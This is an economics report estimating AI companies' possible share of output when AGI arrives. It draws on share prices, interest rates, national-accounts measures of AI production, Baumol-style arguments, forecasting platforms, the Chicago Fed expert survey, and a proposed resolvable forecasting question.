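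These figures are averages over very different futures. A guaranteed $580 billion would justify the same price as a 10% chance of $5.8 trillion and a 90% chance of nothing. If the high-revenue futures are also the ones with AGI, Anthropic's expected share at AGI could be several times its average share, but we can't separate the two using the share price alone.

### What interest rates can reveal

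Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, infer investors' beliefs about AI from real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years or to be killed by AI. When people save less, borrowers must offer higher interest, so either belief should raise long-term rates. In the forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded from low rates that either such AI is probably decades away or investors are badly underestimating it.

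The rate has since risen. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. He thought investors were clearly not very confident that 30% annual growth would come soon. He said 5% growth would be extraordinary for the US economy but hard to detect in interest rates.

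A simple calculation shows how confident bond investors would need to be in transformative AI before interest rates moved a lot. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to people when they are twice as rich, everyone shares equally in growth, and the rate without transformative AI would be 2.75%. The economy grows by 2% a year for ten years, after which growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 30% a year for the next 20 years.

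| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 8 points |
| 100% | 18 points |

A 20% chance of the most dramatic change in economic history would add less than one point to long-term real interest rates. People keep buying bonds as insurance because bonds still pay out if the growth never comes, which is when people will need the money. Long-term real rates have risen by 3 to 4 points since the low point of the COVID recession, which Halperin attributes mainly to monetary policy. An extra 0.8 points for AI on top of that would be very hard to identify.

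This insurance motive also explains why Wachter and Wachter can expect 7% long-run growth with a rise of only about half a percentage point in the risk-free interest rate. Low rates are therefore compatible with their investment scenarios.

Economists disagree about whether interest rates should rise or fall. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled an economy in which wealthier households will control more of the AI workforce, and found that one-year rates rose to between 10% and 16%. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a later Maresca paper, in which modelled growth rises from 2% to 11% but the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero.

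We can infer little about AI companies' share of output from interest rates. In the simplest theory, an economy that grows by 10% a year has the same interest rate whether AI companies receive half of its output or one percent. In a more realistic model, who receives the gains could affect interest rates, because workers who fear losing their wages may save more and push rates down. A very large share for AI companies could then coincide with low interest rates.

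## Accounting for AI as an economy of its own

The US national accounts have no line for AI, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* notes. The paper comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP. A line for AI ought to be the best source for its share of output, because national accounts measure what an economy has already produced, while share prices and interest rates reflect what investors expect.

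Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) that AI in the United States produced about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8% of US GDP. They also estimate that this output grew more than 27-fold that year after adjusting for better quality. The AI industry's quality-adjusted output could therefore be thousands of times larger by the time AGI arrives and the industry could still be a small part of GDP.

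### How the accounts record AI

Statisticians sort production by industry and product, and AI spans many of both. Chips fall under manufacturing, models under software publishing, and rented computing under data processing. BEA's detailed tables have thousands of product categories, but *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) found none that contains only AI.

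Most AI also counts as an intermediate good, meaning something a business buys to make something else. Highfill and colleagues, who work at BEA, give the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and writes a program that it sells for $100. GDP rises by only $100, and the figures for final spending show $100 of software and no AI.

GDP still includes the $25 as the AI provider's value added, and the other $75 as the software company's. But the accounts can't show how much the code generator was worth to the software company. If it saved $40 of programmers' time, the gain would appear in the company's profit, and nobody could tell from the accounts that it came from AI.

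Goldman Sachs made a stronger claim, according to Fortune (2025). It estimated that revenue from AI infrastructure had raised "true GDP" by $160 billion since 2022, and that official figures missed most of this. The bank reasoned that a chip counts toward GDP only when somebody buys a final product containing it, such as a laptop. But this rule permanently excludes output only if no final sale follows, as when a company buys computing power to run a free chatbot.

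Statisticians count AI that a company develops for its own use as investment, so it adds to GDP even though nobody sells it. In another of Highfill and colleagues' examples, a telecoms company does $50 of AI research and uses the results to build $50 of customer-service software. Together, the research and the software add $100 to GDP. So official statistics count some of the work that AI developers do for themselves.

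Economists also disagree about how to treat imports, which matter because roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre is computer equipment, much of it made in Asia. Largely because of this disagreement, their estimates of how much of US growth in 2025 came directly from the AI building boom range from zero to 92%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

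When an activity spans several industries, as AI does, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis sometimes builds a satellite account, a separate set of figures that follows the same rules as GDP. It finds the product categories that include the activity, estimates how much of each belongs to it, and totals the value added from those shares. The marine economy made up 1.8% of US GDP in 2022 by this method, and the digital economy made up 10%. These accounts can overlap, and an AI account would include a lot of software that is also in the digital economy account.

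In June 2026, BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year (Arora 2026). He described AI production as including the building of data centres and the energy they use. A share measured that way would cover construction firms and power companies as well as AI developers, so it would not be comparable with most of the forecasts discussed so far.

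The data are also poor. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) suggests that statisticians may have to use the accounts of companies such as Nvidia, because official trade figures do not separate AI chips from other chips. In a 2019 government survey, 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research, but later surveys have not asked about it consistently. Government agencies also do not collect prices specifically for AI products, and measuring growth depends heavily on such prices.

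### From electricity to spending

Korinek and McKelvey avoid most of these problems by starting with electricity. They combine projections of how much power US data centres use for AI with data on how much power each type of chip draws and which types large computing clusters contain. They use these to calculate how many hours each type of chip ran, then multiply each type's hours by the lowest contract price for renting that type.

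For example, if a chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, a gigawatt-hour of electricity runs the chip for about 714,000 hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million of computing.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computing power for AI, in H100 equivalents | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Spending at rental prices | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
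| Spending per H100 equivalent | $34,000 | $27,000 | $20,000 |

Spending grew about 2.4-fold a year and computing power about 3.1-fold. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental price of each type of chip constant, so the whole fall in the last row comes from newer chips that provide more computing power per dollar.

Much of this $219 billion is rent that nobody paid, because companies such as Google and Meta own many of the chips they use. Statisticians similarly include in GDP the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants.

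As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate by adding up worldwide chip sales and assuming that buyers use their chips at a constant intensity. They consider the two estimates consistent, given that the first covers only the United States. The growth rates for 2025 are fairly close, at 166% for the world and 142% for the United States, but the rates for 2024 are 291% for the world and 145% for the United States. Either computing power abroad grew extremely fast in 2024 or one of the methods had a large error that year.

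### The price of a fixed level of quality

When a laptop costs the same as last year's model but is twice as good, statisticians may treat its price as having fallen. The official US price index for computers, which works this way, fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026). Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI falls by that much in six months.

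Their estimate uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models. Other researchers had grouped the models into tiers by benchmark score and recorded the lowest price in each tier every week. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so the arrival of an expensive new model can't by itself raise the index.

Within the tiers, the price of a token (roughly a fragment of a word) fell by 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens each year. But models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as much AI (35 divided by 2.2), a 94% fall in price. For training, Korinek and McKelvey rely on an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given standard falls by about two thirds a year.

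If spending on running models grows 2.4-fold and each dollar buys 16 times as much, output grows about 39-fold. Higher spending accounts for a factor of 2.4, better chips for 1.3 and better models for the remaining 12.5, assuming sellers' profit margins stay the same. Training output grew about ninefold. Averaging the two gives growth of about 24-fold, or over 2,000%, in both 2024 and 2025.

These growth rates depend on benchmarks, and Korinek and McKelvey admit that nobody knows how closely benchmark scores match economic value. Conversable Economist objects that beyond some point, users may get less and less value from extra speed and ability. A shop whose chatbot already answers nearly every customer's question gains little from a model that can also prove theorems. Korinek and McKelvey add that people often use stronger models than a task requires.

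The index also follows the cheapest model in each tier, but many customers buy the newest model, as Anthropic's sales show. These customers care less about a 94% fall in the price of matching last year's quality than about the value of the newer model's quality, which the index doesn't measure.

Even with a much more cautious adjustment, in which a dollar buys four times as much useful AI each year instead of 16, output would grow almost tenfold. The estimate could also be too low, since users may get far more benefit from AI than they pay for. BEA's *Research Spotlights* lists a working paper on how to count free AI services in GDP.

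### An island without people

Korinek and McKelvey turn production into a kind of GDP by imagining that all the data centres and AI labs are on an island. People live elsewhere, so the island imports any human labour it uses, along with electricity, chips and buildings. It exports AI services to the human economy. Training a model counts as investment because the trained model is an asset that the island uses later. "AI GDP" is what the island produces minus what it imports.

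| Item | How they count it | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | Mostly exports | +$164.4 billion |
| Computing for training and research | Investment | +$109.6 billion |
| Electricity | Import | −$11.9 billion |
| Staff who build and run AI services | Import | −$11.0 billion |
| Data-centre staff | Import | −$0.4 billion |
| Chips and buildings | Investment and import, which cancel out | $0 |
| AI GDP | | $250.7 billion |

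AI GDP was $41.9 billion in 2023 and $102.5 billion in 2024. In 2025, it was about as large as the revenue of US passenger airlines and equal to 0.23% of world output.

Unlike the usual measure of value added, AI GDP subtracts wages, and what remains is mostly income for the owners of the chips and models. AI GDP also covers the whole chain from data centre to AI service, so most of it could go to cloud companies and relatively little to OpenAI or Anthropic.

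Korinek and McKelvey calculate the $164.4 billion of AI services by assuming that services are worth 1.5 times the computing used to provide them, rather than by adding up sales. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $18 billion in 2025, roughly a ninth of that figure. Other companies' sales explain part of the difference, but much of it probably consists of free chatbots and AI that large companies run inside their own products. Korinek and McKelvey consider counting free use an advantage of their method, but it means that the 0.8% of US GDP they report is not the share earned by AI developers.

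The estimates also assume that half of all computing power goes to training and research and half to serving users, because companies publish very little about the split. This assumption hardly affects AI GDP in dollars. If 30% went to serving users, the 2025 figure would be $233 billion, and if 70% did, it would be $268 billion. The assumption matters more for quality-adjusted production, which would grow by about 1,700% a year if the share were 30% and 2,900% if it were 70%.

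For forecasts about AGI, this framework has one clear advantage over revenue. AI GDP counts the computing power that a developer uses for its own research as investment, but only at its rental price. If a model did research worth $1 trillion on $10 billion of rented chips, AI GDP would include only the $10 billion.

In dollars, AI GDP grew about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1.5 trillion in 2027 and $3.7 trillion in 2028, or roughly 4% and 10% of US GDP. Growth will probably be slower, because AI GDP is mostly rent on chips, and data-centre spending is forecast to grow less than 2.4-fold a year.

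### A share of spending and a share of output

Suppose AI companies sell $100 billion of services in a $31 trillion economy, a 0.32% share. Over the next year they produce 16 times as much and the price falls by 94%. Their sales are then 16 × 0.06 × $100 billion = $96 billion, and if the rest of the economy stays the same, their share is 0.31%. After three such years they produce about 4,100 times as much as they did at the start, but their sales are $88 billion, a 0.29% share.

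In 2024 and 2025, spending rose only because the quantity of AI sold grew 39-fold a year. Prices are falling so quickly that an AI company has to sell 16 times as much each year to keep its revenue constant.

A forecaster can also measure AI's share of real output, which is based on quantities instead of spending. Adding quantities of AI to quantities of bread or haircuts requires prices, so the share depends on which year's prices the forecaster uses. The table values AI GDP at two sets of prices.

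| | AI produced in 2023 | AI produced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At 2023 prices | $42 billion | $31,200 billion |
| At 2025 prices | $0.3 billion | $251 billion |

At 2023 prices, the AI produced in 2025 was worth more than everything the United States produced in 2023. Customers would not have bought that much at those prices, so the comparison does not mean that AI already makes up half of the economy.

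BEA solves this by averaging the growth rates calculated at old and new prices. If all the measured improvement in AI had reached final products, it would have added about 9 percentage points to US growth in 2025 at 2024 prices, but less than one point at 2025 prices. With BEA's type of average, the figure is about 5 points. Korinek and McKelvey's own upper bound for 2025 is similar, at 4 points, and their bound for 2024 is 2 points.

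They don't think official statistics are that far wrong today. Earlier research on computers and the internet concluded that GDP missed some improvements, but too few to explain why productivity growth had slowed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and growth, also predicts that statisticians will keep up reasonably well, partly because later revisions of GDP have shown little consistent bias. That evidence is limited, since revisions can't correct errors in measuring quality that appear in both the old and new estimates.

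AI companies' share of GDP in a given year measures spending at that year's prices, so it could be low even if there is an enormous amount of AI.

### Why a cheap input can shrink

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why fast-improving industries can become a smaller part of the economy. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, while a factory needs far fewer workers per product. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or people would stop becoming musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of spending goes to the industry that has improved least.

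In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. If some essential tasks are hard to automate, those tasks limit growth and absorb most of the spending, however good AI becomes at everything else.

A hypothetical consulting project requires 50 hours of analysis and 50 hours of meetings, both at $100 an hour. AI learns to do the analysis, while people still hold the meetings. The price of AI analysis starts out the same as that of human analysis, then falls by 94% a year.

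| | Paid for AI | Paid to people | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first matches people | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| One year later | $300 | $5,000 | 6% |
| Two years later | $18 | $5,000 | 0.4% |

AI does the same work in every row. The client's bill falls by almost half in the first year and then can hardly fall further, because the meetings cost $5,000 no matter how cheap analysis becomes.

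Korinek and McKelvey think something like this happened with semiconductors. Chips improved enormously for decades, but the price of a given level of performance fell so fast that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable.

#### When the share grows instead

Whether a cheaper input takes a smaller share of spending depends on how easily buyers can use it in place of other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the simplest model,

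AI spending / other spending = constant × (AI price / other prices)^(1−σ).

In the consulting project σ is zero, because no amount of analysis can replace a meeting. As the price of AI falls, its share of spending shrinks if σ is below one and grows if σ is above one, because buyers then switch to AI readily enough to outweigh the lower price. The table assumes that AI starts with a 1% share and that its price falls each year to a sixteenth of the previous year's.

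| σ | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 2.3% | 5% |
| 2 | 14% | 72% |

A σ of about 1.3 would produce the growth in Korinek and McKelvey's figures, where output rises 39-fold as the price falls to a sixteenth. This estimate is only a rough guide to demand, because their spending figures come from chips in use, and companies buy many of those chips in the hope of future customers. But customers' spending is rising too. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI developers already account for a noticeable fraction of the US software industry's output. So far, then, AI's share has not shrunk in the way Baumol's argument would suggest.

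The likely reason is that AI keeps taking on new tasks. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, spending on each automated task shrinks as it gets cheaper, but newly automated tasks add to the total, so AI's overall share grows if new tasks arrive quickly enough. AGI would automate many tasks at once, so AI's share could rise sharply around that time. Once AI did all cognitive work, no cognitive tasks would be left to add, and further price cuts could shrink the share again unless robots began to automate physical work.

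Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to differ from semiconductors for a related reason. Better chips mainly helped people do more, so the supply of human time limited their effect. AI may replace the people, and if it could also hold the consultants' meetings, the $5,000 minimum would disappear. They suggest that customers would then compare the price of AI with a human wage instead of with last year's AI, so the price might fall more slowly or even rise. Growth in AI production would then show up much more directly in GDP.

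That outcome requires the price of AI to stay high. Customers may be willing to pay a human wage for AI, but they won't need to if several developers sell equally good systems and have computing power to spare. Korinek and McKelvey note that prices for computing power have been rising, and a lasting shortage of chips could keep AI expensive. Without such a shortage, AI could do all the world's remote work and its sellers would still earn far less than the $20 trillion in Erdil's forecast.

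## What surveys and forecasting platforms say

The forecasts so far derive AI companies' share from things like wages, chips or stock prices. A more direct method is to ask people. Nobody seems to have asked a large group how big AI companies will be when AGI arrives, but forecasters have answered some related questions.

The closest question to this report's is Matthew Barnett's *What will be the real world GDP* (Metaculus, 2020), in which users of the forecasting website estimate the size of the world economy in the year AGI is deployed. In October 2024, it had 52 forecasters and a median of $165.5 trillion. Their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of less than $120.3 trillion, a 25% chance of more than $410.2 trillion, and a 2.9% chance of more than $100 quadrillion, about 900 times today's output. A year later, it had the same number of forecasters and a median of $166 trillion.

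### What a $165 trillion economy implies

A forecaster could reach $165 trillion by expecting AGI late or by expecting fast growth before it. For simplicity, the table starts from a rounded $110 trillion in 2026, although the World Bank's estimate for 2025 was $118 trillion.

| World output at AGI | Year the world gets there at 3% growth | Annual growth needed if AGI arrives in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
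| $120.3 trillion (lower quartile) | 2029 | 1.5% |
| $165.5 trillion (median) | 2040 | 7% |
| $410.2 trillion (upper quartile) | 2070 | 25% |

Someone who expects AGI in 2040 can therefore give the median answer without expecting AI to affect growth. Real GDP is measured in a particular year's prices, and US prices have risen by about a quarter since the question opened. If the forecasters were thinking in 2020 dollars, their median is about $205 trillion in today's dollars, which world GDP would reach around 2047 at 3% growth.

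The median is compatible with almost any share for AI companies. If AGI arrives in 2032 and the economy would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, AI must have added about $34 trillion to annual output, or 21% of the total. AI companies could receive most of that or very little. If AGI arrives in 2040, AI may have added nothing, though AI companies could still have taken sales from other businesses.

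Two related Metaculus questions cover the period after AGI. In October 2025 the median forecast for average world growth five years after AGI was 8.6% a year, and the median for output per person was $30,400. The two medians are fairly consistent with each other. If a $166 trillion economy grows by 8.6% a year for five years, it reaches $251 trillion, or $29,500 per person for a population of 8.5 billion. But only 33 people had answered one question and 17 the other. Over the previous year, the growth median had fallen from 10.5% and the income median had risen from $24,500, so the two had been much less consistent a year earlier.

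### Forecasts of AI revenue

Metaculus also has questions about AI companies' revenue, but on fixed dates rather than in the year AGI arrives. In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), nine forecasters predicted the three companies' combined annualized revenue at the end of 2025. In March 2025 their median was $17.5 billion, with a 25% chance of more than $28.3 billion. According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $30 billion, so the median forecast from nine months earlier was too low by a factor of at least 1.7.

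A larger group made the same kind of error in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which asked people to predict what would happen during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Revenue growth matters more than benchmark scores for a forecast of the share.

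The pattern may be continuing. One forecaster predicted that the three companies' combined annualized revenue would rise from $30.5 billion in December 2025 to $110 billion in December 2026. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic already had a combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion.

The revenue question with the most forecasters is *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (IY, 2025), which covers revenue in 2027. Metaculus showed an 82.5% chance when only two people had answered, and 54% by October 2025, when there were 141 forecasters. Anthropic's run rate has since reached $81 billion, and it would bring in $100 billion during 2027 if it grew about 40% a year from October. That is well below its recent pace, so 54% now looks too low.

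### The Chicago Fed survey

The most thorough survey of AI's economic effects is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public answered the survey, which took eight hours on average. The paper groups the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

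The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. Of the 69 economists who responded, 24 came from the group that works on AI and only two from the group of especially well-known economists. The respondents were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. The weighting made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for economists with strong views about AI being more willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

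Respondents forecast the US economy twice, first as they actually expected it to develop and then on the assumption that AI had reached one of three levels by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and write a literature review as well as a good PhD student.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
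- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent.

An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents had to decide how quickly employers would adopt it. The rapid scenario is close to AGI, but it also includes good robots, which most forecasters' definitions of AGI do not require. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

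#### Growth in each scenario

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, expected | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, expected | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

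Even the economists' ordinary forecast is optimistic compared with most government and private forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine of these, and eight were for growth of between 1.9% and 2.1% in the late 2020s. But no group's median forecast was close to explosive growth. If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects US growth 20 years later to be about as fast as it was in many good years of the twentieth century.

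Economists most often explained this by pointing out that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The groups' forecasts for the 2020s were similar, but their long-run forecasts differed more. AI experts expected much faster growth than economists did in the rapid scenario, and 8% unemployment compared with the economists' 6%. Superforecasters expected less adoption, with generative AI assisting with 33% of work hours by 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 62% for economists and 60% for AI experts.

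#### What the answers imply about AI companies

Karger and colleagues did not ask about AI companies' share of GDP, but some of the economists' other answers put rough limits on it.

| Economists' median | Recent level | 2030, slow | 2030, moderate | 2030, rapid | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of US output | 55.5% | 55% | 54% | 52% | 45% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 8% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 62% |
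| AI's share of US electricity | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 15% |

Economists expected growth of 2% a year in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one. After five years, the economy would be 6.5% larger in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Workers would also receive a smaller share of it, so the income that doesn't go to workers would be higher by about 6% of US GDP, or $1.9 trillion a year.

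AI developers would have to share that $1.9 trillion with chip makers, cloud firms and every business that uses AI to cut costs. If they received a tenth of it, they would earn $190 billion a year from the United States, or 0.6% of its GDP. They could earn more by taking profits from other companies, and their revenue would be higher than their income because it also covers costs. Still, the median answers are hard to reconcile with AI developers making up a tenth of the US economy when something like AGI first exists.

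The economists' overall median forecast, that AI would use 4% of US electricity in 2030, may already be out of date. In Korinek and McKelvey's accounts, the US spent $11.9 billion on electricity for AI in 2025. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 3.4% of all the electricity the country uses, and the computing power it ran was tripling every year.

### Whether economists are forecasting AGI at all

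Published growth forecasts differ far more than the survey answers do. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compares 14 of them. They range from one by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who expects AI to have very little effect, to one from Epoch AI's GATE model, which simulates an economy that automates everything.

| Forecast | Effect on annual growth | What AI can do |
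|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | adds 0.07 points to productivity growth | affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | adds 0.15 points | businesses eventually automate 23% of exposed tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel | adds 0.7 to 1.3 points | helps about as much as electricity or computers did |
| Goldman Sachs | adds 1.5 points | office tasks of up to medium difficulty |
| Korinek and Suh | raises growth to 18% | every task within 20 years |
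| GATE | raises growth to 30% | every task by 2034 |

Acemoglu starts from research suggesting that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the US economy. He assumes that businesses will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each of these tasks, and labour makes up about 57% of costs, so total productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.71% over the decade.

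Each of these inputs describes AI at about the time he wrote. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) complains that most academic forecasts work this way. The forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel effectively assume that AI will stop improving, so neither shows what the economy will look like when AGI arrives. Only two of the 14, Korinek and Suh's and GATE, model AI that can do everything. Even these two are not quite predictions. For example, GATE's lead author, Erdil, does not personally expect 30% growth in the next ten years.

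A low growth forecast doesn't rule out a large AI industry. By Acemoglu's estimates, the labour cost of the affected tasks is 2.6% of GDP, and employers would still pay 73% of that cost after the savings. If AI companies received all of this remaining spending, their revenue would be 1.9% of US GDP, or nearly $600 billion a year. In practice, much of it would go to employees who use AI to work faster.

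These forecasts are also easy to misread. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes Korinek's 18% and Acemoglu's 0.71% as 25-fold apart, but Korinek's figure is growth in one year and Acemoglu's is a total over ten years. The annual figures differ by a factor of about 250.

#### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, if Acemoglu believed in AGI, his forecast would be much closer to Korinek's. Karger and colleagues tested the idea by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts of late-2020s growth into four parts.

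| Source of variation | Part of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists disagreed far more about how a given level of AI would affect growth than about which level AI would reach. An economist at the upper quartile gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and one at the lower quartile gave it 6.7%. The median economist thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so this difference changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. When economists all assumed rapid progress, their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% at the lower quartile to 4.5% at the upper, a gap of 1.6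 points.

This is good evidence about the economists who answered, but it only partly contradicts Cunningham. He was comparing published forecasts, which differ enormously in their assumptions about what AI can do. Few survey respondents held views as extreme as GATE's forecasts. The researchers also acknowledge that two people could accept the rapid scenario and still imagine quite different AI, for example because one doubted what it says about robots. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about AI, though they think this effect was small.

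A growth model from RAND, a research organisation, gives a larger effect of AI on growth than the surveyed economists did. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Over 20 years, the second economy grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. The median is twice the 1.3-point difference between the economists' slow and rapid scenarios. However, the model leaves out the cost of adjusting to AI and any policies that would hold it back, and the economists gave slow adjustment as the main reason for their low forecasts.

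### Problems with the answers

Karger and colleagues showed respondents a chart of past growth next to each question and suspect that some kept their forecasts too close to it. They also cut off the combined distributions at 10% growth, which hides the most extreme answers but does not affect the medians in the tables above.

Respondents may not fully imagine the scenario they have been told to assume. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that things "would go bananas". If a specialist can overlook this question for that long, a respondent with a dozen other questions to answer may well skip it too.

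A median can also hide a substantial chance of dramatic change. Someone who sees a 30% chance of explosive growth and a 70% chance of ordinary growth will give a median forecast of ordinary growth. AI companies' share could plausibly be anything from 0.1% to 20%, so the upper end of a forecast is at least as informative as the middle.

Small differences in wording matter much more for the share than for GDP. Barnett's question concerns the year AGI is "deployed", while a related Metaculus question uses "developed". If a developer tests its AGI privately for a year before selling it, world output might be 3% higher at deployment than at development, but AI revenue could have tripled.

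Forecasters also have little reason to update their answers. Barnett's question closes in 2200, so those who answered it may never learn how accurate they were, whereas an investor who misjudges Anthropic can lose money within a week. This probably helps explain why the median hardly moved between 2024 and 2025, while AI revenue grew more than fourfold.

### A question that could be settled

A recent bet shows how to write a question that people can settle. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that AI would cause explosive growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. At these odds his side breaks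 even if its chance of winning is 20%, so his side should believe the chance is higher and Moll's side should believe it is lower.

The bet's terms name the exact government data series. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so recovery from a recession does not count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100, it would have grown by 18% from its low, but nobody would win. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. Revisions to the data don't reopen the bet once it is settled. The bet's main weakness is that the two sides have not yet chosen someone to settle disputes, and may already be arguing when they do.

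A question about AI companies' share when AGI arrives needs similar detail. Here is one possible version.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | What will AI developers' annualized revenue be, as a percentage of gross world product, in the quarter when an AI system first meets the AGI criterion? |
| AGI criterion | Working without human help, the system matches or beats the median experienced professional in at least 18 of 20 occupations that people can do from home, at no more than the professional's pay. A named independent tester chooses the occupations in advance and sets ten unpublished projects in each, which take a person between a day and a month. Graders do not know who did the work. |
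| Firms | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, plus the developer of the system that passes, if it is another company. |
| Numerator | Worldwide revenue from AI models and products built on them in that quarter, times four, minus fees to sales partners and sales to other firms on the list. Advertising does not count. |
| Denominator | The World Bank's first estimate of world GDP for that calendar year, in current US dollars. |
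| Date | The question is void if no system passes by the end of 2040. Otherwise it settles at the end of the year after a system passes. |
| Source | Company accounts. If a firm publishes none, Epoch AI's revenue data. An arbiter named when the question opens decides disputes. |

The AGI criterion deliberately excludes revenue, jobs and growth, because including them would make forecasters assume part of the answer. It does include cost, as the Chicago Fed survey did. Otherwise, a system that cost $10,000 an hour could count as AGI, which would make the date earlier and probably the share smaller. The tester would need to examine each new leading model within about three months. With annual tests, AGI could exist for nearly a year before anyone confirmed it, and AI revenue might triple in that time.

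Google and Meta are the hardest firms to measure, because their accounts mix AI with advertising. The arbiter would have to publish a method for separating the two before forecasting begins. For private companies, the database described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* tracks revenue, staff and spending on computing, though the accuracy of its revenue figures depends on the reports they come from.

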